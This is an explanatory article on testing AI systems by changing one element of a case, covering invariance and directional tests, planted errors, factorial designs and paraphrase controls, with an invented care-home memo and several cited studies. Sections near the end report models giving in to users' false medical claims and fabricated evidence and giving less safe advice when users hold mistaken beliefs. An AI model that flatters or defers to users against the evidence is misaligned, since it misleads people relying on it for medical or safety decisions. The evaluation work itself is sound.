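# Testing AI systems by changing one element of a case: dose, deletion, planted-error and pressure tests

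## What a one-change test measures and where the method comes from

A one-change test, or sensitivity test, evaluates an artificial intelligence (AI) system by running it on two versions of a case that differ in one element and comparing the outputs. The output should change accordingly if that element is relevant to the question, and stay the same if it isn't. The method suits systems that read documents and return a judgement, such as a risk assessment or a diagnosis, because for many such judgements nobody can say exactly what the right output is.

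Suppose the manager of a care home writes a memo proposing to replace some of the night staff with fall sensors, which raise an alarm when a resident falls. The manager reports that residents have 60 falls a year at night and that the sensors miss 5% of falls, and concludes that 3 falls a year would go undetected. In one paragraph, the manager explains that the sensors stop working in a power cut and that the remaining staff would then check the rooms on foot. The home gives the memo to an AI system and asks whether to go ahead. The system returns a recommendation (approve, approve with conditions, or reject), a risk score from 0 to 100, and a list of concerns. Because the case and the system are invented, any output in the example is only a supposition.

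Suppose the system recommends approval with conditions, puts the risk at 40 and lists two sensible concerns. We cannot tell from this output alone whether the system read the memo carefully or whether it gives about 40 to every proposal involving sensors, whatever the miss rate.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

The usual remedy is to test on more cases. An evaluator collects many questions with known answers, keeps them out of the training material, and measures the share that the system gets right, called held-out accuracy. For the care home, this might mean a hundred memos from different homes, each with a verdict from experts. But those memos would differ from one another in many ways at once. If the small homes happened to send in the worse plans, a system that used only the size of the home would agree with the experts most of the time, and the evaluator would learn nothing about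 falls from its high score.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) call such patterns systematic gaps. One of their examples comes from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in contradictions but almost never in pairs where the second sentence follows. This gap is an accident of how people wrote the sentences. Because it appears in both the training and test data, a model that has learned to associate the word "cat" with contradiction scores higher on the test.

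Gardner and colleagues propose contrast sets. An expert slightly edits a question from the test set so that the correct answer changes but the accidental features stay the same. In one example, the model sees a pair of photographs and has to judge a true sentence about two chow dogs facing each other. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the sentence false, though nearly every word stays the same. Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the originals, even though nobody had chosen the edits to fool a model. They also propose a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which gives credit only when the model answers every version in a set correctly. A system that judged memos by the size of the home would get no credit, because the home is the same size in both versions and it would give the same answer to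 both.

Gardner and colleagues point out that failing this kind of test shows that the model's rule is wrong near that case, but passing does not show that the rule is right, because no expert can write out every nearby version.

Commercial software had the same weakness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested sentiment analysis programs, which label text as positive, negative or neutral. One model, RoBERTa, scored 94.8% on a standard benchmark. The researchers then added a hostile sentence, such as "You are lame.", to tweets addressed to airlines. RoBERTa's sentiment score became noticeably more positive in 13.2% of those tests, and the score from Google's commercial product did so in 34.6%. The researchers also swapped place names, such as Cuba for Canada, which should make no difference to whether a customer is happy. Google's product failed 20.8% of those tests.

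These models are from 2019, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. It still matters that respectable accuracy scores concealed particular faults. Developers also can't tell from a single percentage where to look for faults. In a user study, the team behind a commercial sentiment model ran these tests on its own product, which it had already tested extensively, and found bugs it had not known about.

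### The parts of a test

A case is everything the system receives: the documents, the question and any earlier conversation. The base version is the case before the change, and the edited version is the case after it. The target edit is the change whose effect the tester wants to measure. A harmless edit, used for comparison, is a rewording of similar size that should not alter the output. The expected response is what a sound system should do after the target edit. The tester writes it down before running the test, because almost any change in output is easy to explain once the tester has seen it.

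Software engineers have equivalent terms. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines the base version as a source test case, the edited version as a follow-up test case, and the expected response as a metamorphic relation, which is a property that must hold between the inputs and outputs of a correct program. If x is the base version, x′ is the edited version, and f(x) and f(x′) are their outputs, the tester checks a condition on all four, R(x, x′, f(x), f(x′)), without having to specify what f(x) should have been. For example, nobody knows whether the care-home memo deserves a risk score of 40 or 55, but it is much easier to agree that the memo should score higher if the sensors miss 20% of falls than if they miss 5%.

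The simplest condition is that the output stays the same, f(x′) = f(x). If the tester changes only the name of the care home, the recommendation, the score and the concerns should all stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues call this an invariance test. If a system's answers vary a little from run to run, its scores won't always match exactly, so the tester needs to allow a margin, based on comparison with harmless edits.

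Other edits should move the output in a known direction. If s is the risk score, raising the miss rate should give s(x′) > s(x). Ribeiro and colleagues call this a directional expectation test, though their own examples often require less. After the added insult, they required only that the sentiment not rise, which is sensible because a tweet may already be at the bottom of the scale. Similarly, the memo's recommendation may stay the same when the miss rate goes from 5% to 6%, but it should never change from rejection to approval.

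Other edits should make the system raise a specific point, p, which belongs in the list of concerns for the edited case, L(x′), but would be out of place in the list for the original, L(x). If the tester has put an arithmetical mistake into the memo, p is the remark that the figure is wrong. The tester has to check the list rather than the risk score, because a five-point rise in the score could have a cause other than the system finding the mistake.

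A common summary for the first two kinds is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the categorical answer differs between the two versions. For the memo, the categorical answer is the recommendation, so a score that rises from 40 to 55 while the recommendation stays at "approve with conditions" does not count as a flip.

Whether a flip is good or bad depends on the case. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) separate sensitivity from appropriateness. A test can show that a model's answer depends on a patient's gender, but whether it should is a medical question. The clinical study they re-examined had removed questions about conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer before swapping the patients' gender. Otherwise, "stay the same" would have been the wrong expected response for some questions. Someone who knows the subject, such as medicine or care homes, therefore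 has to decide what the expected response is.

The tester also has to choose the edit without searching for one that makes the system fail. Gardner and colleagues distinguish their sets from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered until the model's decision changes even though the correct answer stays the same. They advise writing the edits without watching a model's outputs, because the edits otherwise become skewed towards that particular model's quirks. They estimate that, for many of the datasets they worked on, writing about a thousand edited questions took roughly one person-week.

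### Where the method comes from

The idea is older than language models, and its clearest early statement concerns ordinary programs. A test oracle is a way to check whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have none. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. When the network is large, nobody can confirm by hand that a route of length 34 is the shortest. But if every link can carry traffic both ways, the shortest route from a to c must be as long as the shortest route from c to a. The tester can therefore swap the two ends and run the program again. If the lengths differ, the program has a fault, and the tester doesn't need to know the true distance to detect it.

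Chen and colleagues noted that testers throw away tests that a program passes, and proposed using each passed test to build the next one. In their example, a program searches for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Asked for 25, it correctly returns position 6. The follow-up tests ask for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7. The program reports both as missing. An error in one line makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the right half of the list, and it passed the first test by luck. Invariance and directional tests on language models descend from this work, and Ribeiro and colleagues credit it.

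Planted-error tests have a separate origin, in a method that Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in 1972 for estimating how many faults remain in a program. Pfleeger (1998) explains it in *Software Quality*. One member of the team secretly inserts S faults, and the others search for faults. If they find s of the inserted faults and n of the program's own, and both kinds are equally easy to find, then the program had about N = Sn/s faults of its own. A team that finds 70 of 100 inserted faults has probably missed about 30% of the real ones.

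Mills's method resembles one that biologists use to count fish, in which they release marked fish into a lake and see what fraction of a later catch is marked. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, draws the comparison and works through the numbers. If a program has 80 faults of its own and 20 planted ones, and a debugger finds 25 faults, 5 of them planted, the formula correctly estimates that the program has 80 faults of its own. If 6 of the 25 are planted, the estimate falls to 63, and if 4 are planted, it rises to 105, because a difference of one fault has a large effect when the counts are small.

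A tester of AI systems can usually ignore the estimate of remaining faults and use the simpler detection rate, s/S, but the conditions attached to it still apply. In the procedure the 1977 report describes, the debugger does not know how many faults are planted or which ones they are. Pfleeger also notes that the planted faults must resemble the real ones in kind and difficulty, which is hard to arrange before anyone has seen the real ones.

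Social scientists came to the paired design through a different problem. An economist can use survey data to compare Black and white workers with the same schooling and experience, but any remaining gap in pay or job offers might come from things employers see in applicants that surveys don't record. Some researchers sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but the actors still differed in many small ways and knew what the study was for. Others, in Britain from 1970 onwards, mailed written applications instead.

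In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) followed the British approach on a larger scale. They answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, and randomly gave each one a name that sounded white (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker) or African-American (Lakisha Washington, Jamal Jones). Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, the quality of the résumés cannot account for the gap.

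The same experiment included a directional comparison, in which a better résumé should bring more callbacks. The callback rate rose from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American-sounding names, an increase small enough to be due to chance. An edit that changes the output in one setting may do very little in another, so one pair of versions is weak evidence about a system's general behaviour.

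Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé under two names, so they compared averages over thousands of applications. Someone testing an AI system can submit each version in a fresh session, with nothing carried over from the other, and compare the answers case by case. These tests still share a weakness with the résumé study. The researchers wanted to vary race but could only vary names, which some employers may not have noticed or may have taken as a sign of something else. Any edit to a text can likewise change more than the tester intends.

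### Four tests on one memo

Researchers have not settled on a name for this method. Yang and colleagues call it counterfactual prompting, which they define as changing a single factor in the input and measuring the change in the output. Rawal and Toneva (2024), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, write of input perturbations and invariances, and perturbation testing is another name for the same practice. Particular edits also have names. Among the earlier studies that Yang and colleagues list, some use truncation or mistake injection on a model's written reasoning, and others put hints into the prompt. The terms dose test, deletion test, planted-error test and pressure test describe what the tester does to the case, but the literature mostly uses other names for the same procedures.

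A dose test sets one risk input at several levels and tracks how the output changes. A deletion test removes one relevant item. A planted-error test inserts one known mistake, and a pressure test adds insistence, authority or incentive without changing the facts. All four can start from the same care-home memo.

| Test | Base version | Target edit | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose test | The sensors miss 5% of 60 falls, so 3 go undetected | Set the miss rate at 10%, 20% and 40%, with 6, 12 and 24 undetected falls | Move in a stated direction: the risk score rises at each level, and the recommendation never becomes more favourable |
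| Deletion test | One paragraph covers power failure | Remove the paragraph | Raise a stated point: the concerns include the lack of any plan for a power cut |
| Planted-error test | 5% of 60 falls gives 3 undetected falls | Replace 3 with 0.3 and leave the 5% and the 60 alone | Raise a stated point: the concerns include the wrong figure |
| Pressure test | The question is whether to go ahead | Add one sentence: the director expects approval today | Stay the same: recommendation, score and concerns |

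The dose test and the planted-error test both change the memo's total number of undetected falls. In the dose test, the tester changes the miss rate and then updates the total to match, because otherwise the system might react to the contradiction instead of the larger risk. In the planted-error test, the tester changes only the total, so that it contradicts the other figures in the memo. A system can catch the error by multiplying 60 by 5%.

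The deletion test is harder in one respect, because the edited memo no longer mentions electricity. To raise the point, the system has to supply the knowledge that sensors need power. The tester can add a directional condition here too. Removing the only plan for a power cut gives no reason to think the proposal is safer, so the risk score should not fall.

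## How to change one element and nothing else

All four tests on the care-home memo require the tester to change one thing and leave the rest alone. This takes care in a written document, because the same fact often appears in several sentences and other figures depend on it.

### Making the pair

The tester first names the variable as a fact about the world. In the dose test, the variable is the share of night-time falls that the sensors miss, which the tester might raise from 5% to 20%. Defining it as "the percentage in the second paragraph" would be a mistake, because the memo may mention the miss rate elsewhere.

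The tester then reads the whole case and marks every sentence that the new value would make false or odd. In the short memo, the number of undetected falls has to rise from 3 to 12, or the edit will introduce a contradiction.

A longer memo would need more edits. Suppose the manager promises about one undetected fall every four months in the summary, and claims on a later page that the sensors catch 19 falls in 20. At the new miss rate, those figures become one a month and 16 in 20. Words that carry a judgement are harder to edit. If the manager wrote "only 3 falls", changing it to "only 12 falls" makes the manager sound careless, and the system might mark the plan down for that. The simplest solution is to take "only" out of both versions.

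The tester also has to decide what stays fixed. A real home whose sensors missed a fifth of all falls might keep more staff on at night. The edited memo should still leave the staffing unchanged, because the tester wants to measure the effect of the miss rate alone.

The next step is to check the edited memo for consistency by recalculating each figure from the others and reading the memo as if no other version existed. It should also agree with facts outside the memo. If it names a real sensor with a published miss rate of 5%, a system that has information about the product may treat 20% as an error. To avoid a similar problem when generating 50 fictional patients, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, made the probability of some traits depend on others. Choosing each trait independently would have produced too many impossible people,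 such as a retired 19-year-old.

Finally, the tester gives both memos, unlabelled and in random order, to people who don't know the hypothesis, and asks them to list every difference between the memos' claims about the home. They should list only the miss rate and its consequences. If one of them adds that the manager seems less competent in one memo, the edit has changed something else. At least one reader should know the subject, because a lay reader might not notice, for instance, that sensors with a 20% miss rate no longer meet a standard cited in the memo.

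### Why an edit carries more than its variable

Some edits change several things at once, however careful the tester is. Suppose a tester changes the name Margaret Ellis to Darren Ellis to see whether the manager's sex affects the recommendation. Many British readers would guess that Margaret is older than Darren, and some would guess that they belong to different social classes. Changing the surname too might signal a different ethnicity. If the recommendation changes, sex is only one possible reason. The names on Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés had the same problem.

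In causal inference, the study of how to measure the effects of interventions, a compound treatment is an intervention that bundles the variable of interest with other changes. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because a tester can only change a variable by changing words, and those words have other properties that may affect the output.

This would do no harm if every way of expressing a value had the same effect. Researchers in causal inference call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance. For the memo, it means that f(w₁) = f(w₂) when w₁ and w₂ are versions that express a 20% miss rate in different words.

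The assumption can easily fail. The memo could state the new miss rate as "miss 20% of falls", "miss one fall in five" or "detect 80% of falls". Suppose the base version scores 40 and these three wordings score 55, 58 and 47. The same change in miss rate then appears to raise the score by 15, 18 or 7 points. A tester who tried only the last wording would report less than half the effect found with the first.

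One remedy is to make the edit narrower. To vary the manager's sex, the tester could change "Ms Ellis" to "Mr Ellis" and leave out the first name, which removes most clues about age and class. But a very explicit edit can reveal what the test is about.

Another remedy is to make the same change in several ways and check whether the effect is stable. If five pairs of names shift the score by about the same amount, the cause is unlikely to be one odd name. But if all five women's names sound older than the men's, age could still explain the result, so the tester should choose names that suggest a range of ages for each sex.

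Yang and colleagues also describe a third approach, estimating an average effect over many wordings. They use a version of it and compare the target edit with harmless paraphrases of similar size.

### Asking experts whether the meaning changed

An expert can check whether an edit has changed a case in a way that matters to the decision. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had physicians do this in *Sense and Sensitivity*, a study of clinical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). The study included 1,954 cases from sources such as exam questions, medical forum posts and messages from cancer patients. With the edited versions, there were 6,232 texts.

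Of the four kinds of edit, one swapped the patient's gender and one removed it. The other two changed the tone of the patient's own words by adding either emphasis, such as "really" and "very", or uncertainty, such as "I think" and "maybe". GPT-4o, one of the five models tested, wrote the edits from instructions and examples.

A patient's gender can appear in many places in a case, so the researchers instructed the model to change pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", nouns such as "wife", the forum shorthand "28F" and the gender field in a health record. Before these edits, they removed every case that mentioned a condition or procedure linked to sex, such as pregnancy or prostate cancer.

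For each text, the models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in for a visit, and whether the patient needed a resource such as a test or referral. Ten physicians answered the same questions for 671 of the cases. Three physicians read each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case, so they could not keep their answers consistent from memory. The majority verdict on the original text counted as the correct answer. Expert checks on this scale are expensive. The study collected 7,356 physician annotations and paid the American physicians $200 an hour.

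On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patients wrote more emphatically. The drop may have come from a fault in the model, but some edits may also have changed the medical facts and made a different answer reasonable.

Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the edit. They filtered the cases separately for each question, which removed about 9% to 27% of them. They also recalculated accuracy on the original versions of the remaining cases, so that both accuracy figures covered the same patients. For the visit question with an uncertain tone, 202 cases remained.

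| Who answered | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy with an uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.6% | 83.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.0% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 83.0% | 61.2% |

GPT-4o gave about 19 fewer correct answers out of 202 when the patients sounded unsure. The stable physician figure is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians' majority answer did not change. But they did not select cases by the models' answers, so the selection does not explain the models' losses. A plain rewording might have caused similar losses, and checking this requires a comparison with harmless edits. All five models are older than the current generation, so we can infer little about newer systems from the size of the drop.

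The filter also has a limit, which Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, because an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove that two texts mean the same thing to a doctor. In one of their examples, a cancer patient reports a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing and asks whether this is a side effect of treatment. In the uncertain version, the patient has "some difficulty" and asks whether it is "likely" a side effect. The physicians recommended a visit and a resource both times, but GPT-4o and three of the other models stopped recommending either after the edit. "Some difficulty" sounds slightly milder than "difficulty", so the edit may have changed the apparent severity as well as the tone. The physicians' unchanged answers show only that the change was too small to affect their decision.

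A stricter check would combine both methods. Blinded readers would compare the versions side by side and list the differences, which could catch small changes in meaning. Separate experts would each judge one version without seeing the other, which could establish whether those changes matter.

### When two variables work together

A tester who changes one variable learns its effect only at the current values of all the others. This can be misleading. Suppose the care home also has a standby generator, so that the memo describes two safeguards against a power cut: the generator and the staff's room checks. The tester writes a version for every combination, and the system gives these invented risk scores:

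| | Staff would check the rooms | Staff would not check the rooms |
|---|---|---|
| The home has a generator | 40 | 40 |
| The home has no generator | 40 | 65 |

A tester who changes one thing at a time starts with both safeguards in place. The score stays at 40 when the tester removes the generator, and again when the tester restores it and removes the room checks. The system is responding sensibly, because either safeguard is enough and the danger appears only when both are missing. But the tester might wrongly conclude that the system ignores power cuts.

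This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Let y₀₀ be the score with both safeguards, y₁₀ the score without the generator, y₀₁ the score without the room checks, and y₁₁ the score with neither. The size of the interaction is

I = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀ = 65 − 40 − 40 + 40 = 25.

If the two effects added up, the interaction I would be zero. The one-at-a-time test never produces y₁₁, the result with both elements changed, so it cannot measure I. A factorial design can, because it runs every combination of values.

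An interaction can also reverse an effect. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions about 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 unproven alternatives. They made very small edits to the questions. In the positive version, the user asks about a treatment "being effective" and later plans to go ahead with it. In the negative version, the user asks about it "being ineffective" and later plans to avoid it. Another model graded the safety of the replies.

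For alternative treatments, 15.4% of conversations were unsafe when the user was positive and 1.6% when the user was negative. For standard treatments, the figures were 8.7% and 13.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. Pooling all the treatments gives 12.2% for positive users and 7.5% for negative ones. A tester who saw only the pooled figures would conclude that negative users get safer advice, even though the results for standard treatments were the reverse.

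The reversal makes sense once the tester treats the variable as whether the user's belief agrees with the evidence. Changing a word so that the user believes a treatment works makes the user wrong if the treatment is unproven, but right if it is a mastectomy for breast cancer. When Kouzy and colleagues regrouped the conversations by this variable, 14.4% were unsafe when the belief disagreed with the evidence and 5.1% when it agreed. The exact rates are less certain than the pattern, because the grading model's overall grade matched the human grade in only 72.7% of a pilot sample.

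Their third variable was whether the user's five messages came in one conversation or in five separate ones, and the results show that the size of an interaction can depend on the scale. A mistaken belief raised the unsafe rate from 8.2% to 21.2% in separate conversations (13 points) and from 2.2% to 8.1% in one conversation (about 6 points), so the effect was about twice as large in separate conversations when measured in percentage points. But the mistaken belief multiplied the odds, meaning the chance of an unsafe result divided by the chance of a safe one, by about three in separate conversations and about four in one conversation. Kouzy and colleagues used odds for their formal test and found no significant interaction. A tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

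Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found another reversal in a study of medical sycophancy, which they define as accepting a user's false claim over the correct medical answer. They varied the user's claimed role, the fabricated evidence the user cited, whether the false claim came before or after the model's first answer, and whether the model's instructions contained the correct answer. A physician checked the false claims, and the researchers replaced seven questions that failed.

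When the user made the claim in the opening question, models gave in 1.99% of the time without evidence and 3.08% of the time when the user cited several fabricated sources. When the user instead challenged an answer the model had already given, citing such sources lowered the rate from 8.69% to 5.67%. The pooled rate fell from 5.16% to 4.30%, so the pooled figures don't show the increase in the first setting.

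Two facts call for caution about this reversal. For challenges after an answer, Ping and colleagues counted only trials where the model had first answered correctly, so the two settings measure slightly different things. The full reversal also appeared in only two of the five models, Mistral-Small-24B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B. In two others, fabricated evidence lowered the rate in both settings.

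### What a factorial design costs

If a case has k variables with two possible values each, changing one at a time requires k + 1 versions of the case, while a full factorial design requires 2ᵏ. That is 5 versions versus 16 for four variables, and 11 versus 1,024 for ten.

Ping and colleagues tested four variables with four, three, two and two values, which makes 48 combinations. They ran each combination on 500 questions with five models and ten repetitions, for 1.2 million trials. Changing one variable at a time from a single base version would have required only 8 versions and 200,000 trials, but could not have revealed the reversal.

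A factorial design is efficient because every run contributes to the estimate for every variable. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used one in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* to test the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 short patient descriptions and varied the patient's race, the patient's sex, an obstacle to care such as lack of transport, and a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". This produced 16 versions of each description and 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

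For each variable, the researchers could compare 480 responses with 480 others. If they had changed one variable at a time and split the same 960 responses equally over five versions, each comparison would have had only 192 responses on each side. They would have needed 2,400 responses to compare 480 with 480 with that design.

Only the misleading remark had a significant effect, which appeared in descriptions where physicians considered two neighbouring levels of urgency reasonable. In those descriptions, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of responses without the remark and 13.3% with it. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the data were too sparse to rule one out. The difference between Black and white patients in how often the tool recommended too little urgency could have been from about −8 to +14 percentage points.

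A factorial design lets researchers measure interactions, but they still have to test for them. Ramaswamy and colleagues planned eight tests, one for each of the four variables on each of two outcomes, so none tested an interaction. They report that the remark mattered in ambiguous cases but not in clear ones. This looks like an interaction between the remark and the ambiguity of the case, but the two results are not directly comparable because the researchers counted any shift in the ambiguous cases and only insufficient urgency in the clear ones.

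The design also recorded two kinds of misleading remark simply as "present": those that falsely reassured the patient and those that raised a false alarm. The result therefore shows that misleading remarks can shift the recommendation, but measuring the effect of reassurance alone would require a separate analysis.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect also takes four times as many runs. Suppose each of the four cells in a 2 × 2 design has n independent runs, and single scores have variance σ². The average effect of one variable is the difference between the mean of 2n runs and the mean of the other 2n, so its estimate has variance σ²/n. The interaction I combines four means of n runs each, so its estimate has variance 4σ²/n.

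The result may not carry over to another system either. Panda and colleagues asked four models to score their fictional patients' risk of hospitalisation. They added up to 50 irrelevant details, such as eye color and pet preference, in batches of five, and combined each step with four styles of prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a prompt that called for formal logic changed how the score drifted as details accumulated. With Llama 3.3, they found no significant interaction of this kind. The experiment took 44,000 runs, and because they added the details in batches, they could not measure the effect of any single one.

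Every combination also needs its own consistent text. Suppose the tester varies both the miss rate (5% or 20%) and the number of falls a year (60 or 120). The number of undetected falls must be 3 or 12 in the home with 60 falls, and 6 or 24 in the home with 120. A tester who writes 12 whenever the miss rate is 20% has planted an error in the memo with 120 falls. The correct figures also contain an interaction, because the higher miss rate adds 9 undetected falls in the home with 60 falls and 18 in the home with 120. A sound system may reasonably raise its score more for the home with 120.

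When a full factorial design would require too many runs, the tester can combine only the variables that have a reason to interact, such as two safeguards against the same failure, and change the others one at a time. The tester can also use a fractional factorial design, which runs a balanced selection of the combinations, for example 8 of the 16 for four variables, but gives less information about interactions. In the usual half-size design for the triage study's variables, an interaction between race and sex would be indistinguishable from one between the obstacle to care and the misleading remark.

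## How to tell a real effect from general instability

Even a perfectly matched pair of memos can produce different outputs for reasons unrelated to the edit. Many AI systems vary between runs on identical input, and many also change their output after harmless rewording.

The variation between runs comes from sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. If the system recommends approval with conditions in 70% of runs of the unedited care-home memo and rejection in the other 30%, two runs of that memo will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A tester who runs each version once therefore has a 42% chance of seeing the recommendation change even when the edit has no effect. Taking the majority of three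 runs for each version lowers this only to 34%.

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token, which removes most of the variation between runs but not the sensitivity to wording. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models at temperature zero on original and reworded questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points when synonyms replaced some of the words, and by 1.64 points when the words stayed the same but the sentence structure changed, for example from active to passive.

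The larger figure probably overstates the sensitivity to wording. In one example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might also make a student who had learned the technical term hesitate. But a fall in accuracy understates the instability, because answers that change from wrong to right cancel out answers that change from right to wrong. Larger models lost more accuracy than small ones on MMLU but less on the other two benchmarks, so they were not reliably steadier.

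### Comparing the target edit with a harmless one

Yang and colleagues propose measuring how much a harmless edit changes the output, then testing whether a target edit of the same size changes it more.

For each case, they count the token changes that turn the base version into the edited version and divide by the number of tokens in the base version. A language model, GPT-5.2, then paraphrases the base version, with instructions to keep the meaning and change the same share of tokens. A program measures the share changed and reruns the model until it is within half a percentage point of the target. After 50 failed attempts, the program uses the closest paraphrase that doesn't exceed the target. In one 58-token question, a woman asks why her arms hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, so the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly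 intense ache".

The control paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit being tested, because larger paraphrases cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped its answer in about 6% of cases, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped it in about 14%.

Let x be the base version, x′ the version with the target edit and x″ the version with the harmless edit. If d measures the distance between two outputs, the extra effect of the target edit in one case is

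Δ = d(f(x), f(x′)) − d(f(x), f(x″)).

If the target edit has no extra effect, the average of Δ over many cases should be about zero. Yang and colleagues test this with a one-sided paired t-test, which compares the average of Δ with its variation between cases. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an average at least this high if there were no such effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

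A flip rate is a single figure for the whole dataset, so researchers use a bootstrap to test the difference between the flip rates for the target edit and the harmless edit. A program draws cases at random, with replacement, until it has a new set as large as the original, then recalculates the difference. It draws each case with both of its edits, so the comparison stays paired. The program repeats this at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the target edit caused no more flips than the harmless edit.

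Yang and colleagues first applied the method to 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing the questions where gender mattered to the diagnosis. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Harmless paraphrases changed 14.1%, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase comparison, a tester might have reported that gender changes about one diagnosis in seven.

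The result was different for a 70-billion-parameter version, where the gender swap flipped 7.4% of answers and paraphrases flipped 6.0%, a small but significant difference (p = 0.04). This model did react to gender, but that accounted for only about 1.4 points of the 7.4% flip rate.

The smaller model is unreliable because it changes 14% of its diagnoses after a trivial rewording, and some of those changes will affect patients. The comparison shows that the fault is general instability, so training the model to ignore gender would probably not fix it.

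### Ways to measure the change

The flip rate counts only changes in the categorical answer, so it leaves out shifts in probability that don't change the answer. Suppose the system's probability of recommending approval falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Approval is still the more likely answer, so this doesn't count as a flip. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 does count as one, even though the drop is smaller.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the probabilities of each answer before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

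JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which some researchers use on its own. JSD is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 has a JSD of about 0.021, and the fall from 0.52 to 0.48 about 0.001. JSD therefore ranks the first change as larger, while the flip rate ranks the second as larger.

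In simulations by Yang and colleagues, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. But JSD gives the same value whether approval falls from 0.95 to 0.85 or rises from 0.85 to 0.95, so it cannot show whether a system favours men or women.

For that, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression coefficient. They gave two Qwen3 models short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Let y be the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse". For each biography, they fitted

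y(x′) − y(x″) = β·d + ε,

where, in this equation, d is +1 if the edit turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β was about −0.5 for both models. Making the person female therefore multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. With 4,472 biographies, chance could not plausibly explain the result.

This bias barely showed in the flip rate. For the larger Qwen3 model, swapping the gender caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than paraphrasing did. The log-odds varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model's extra flips were no longer significant, but its β was still significant.

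A signed coefficient can miss effects because opposite effects cancel. If an edit raises the risk score by 10 points in half of the memos and lowers it by 10 in the other half, the coefficient β is zero even though every score has changed.

JSD and this version of β require the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, which the developers of many commercial systems don't provide. A tester can instead run each version of the case many times and use the share of runs that give each answer. If the system returns a number, such as the care-home risk score, the tester can also compare changes in that number.

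### Published findings after a harmless comparison

Gourabathina is first author of both *Sense and Sensitivity* and MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset that uses the same four kinds of edit, two to the patient's gender and two to the tone. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that these edits influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama 3.1 models on 100 patient descriptions. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change. Only 5 tests found a significant difference between the effect of the edit and that of paraphrasing, all for the emphatic edit and the smaller model.

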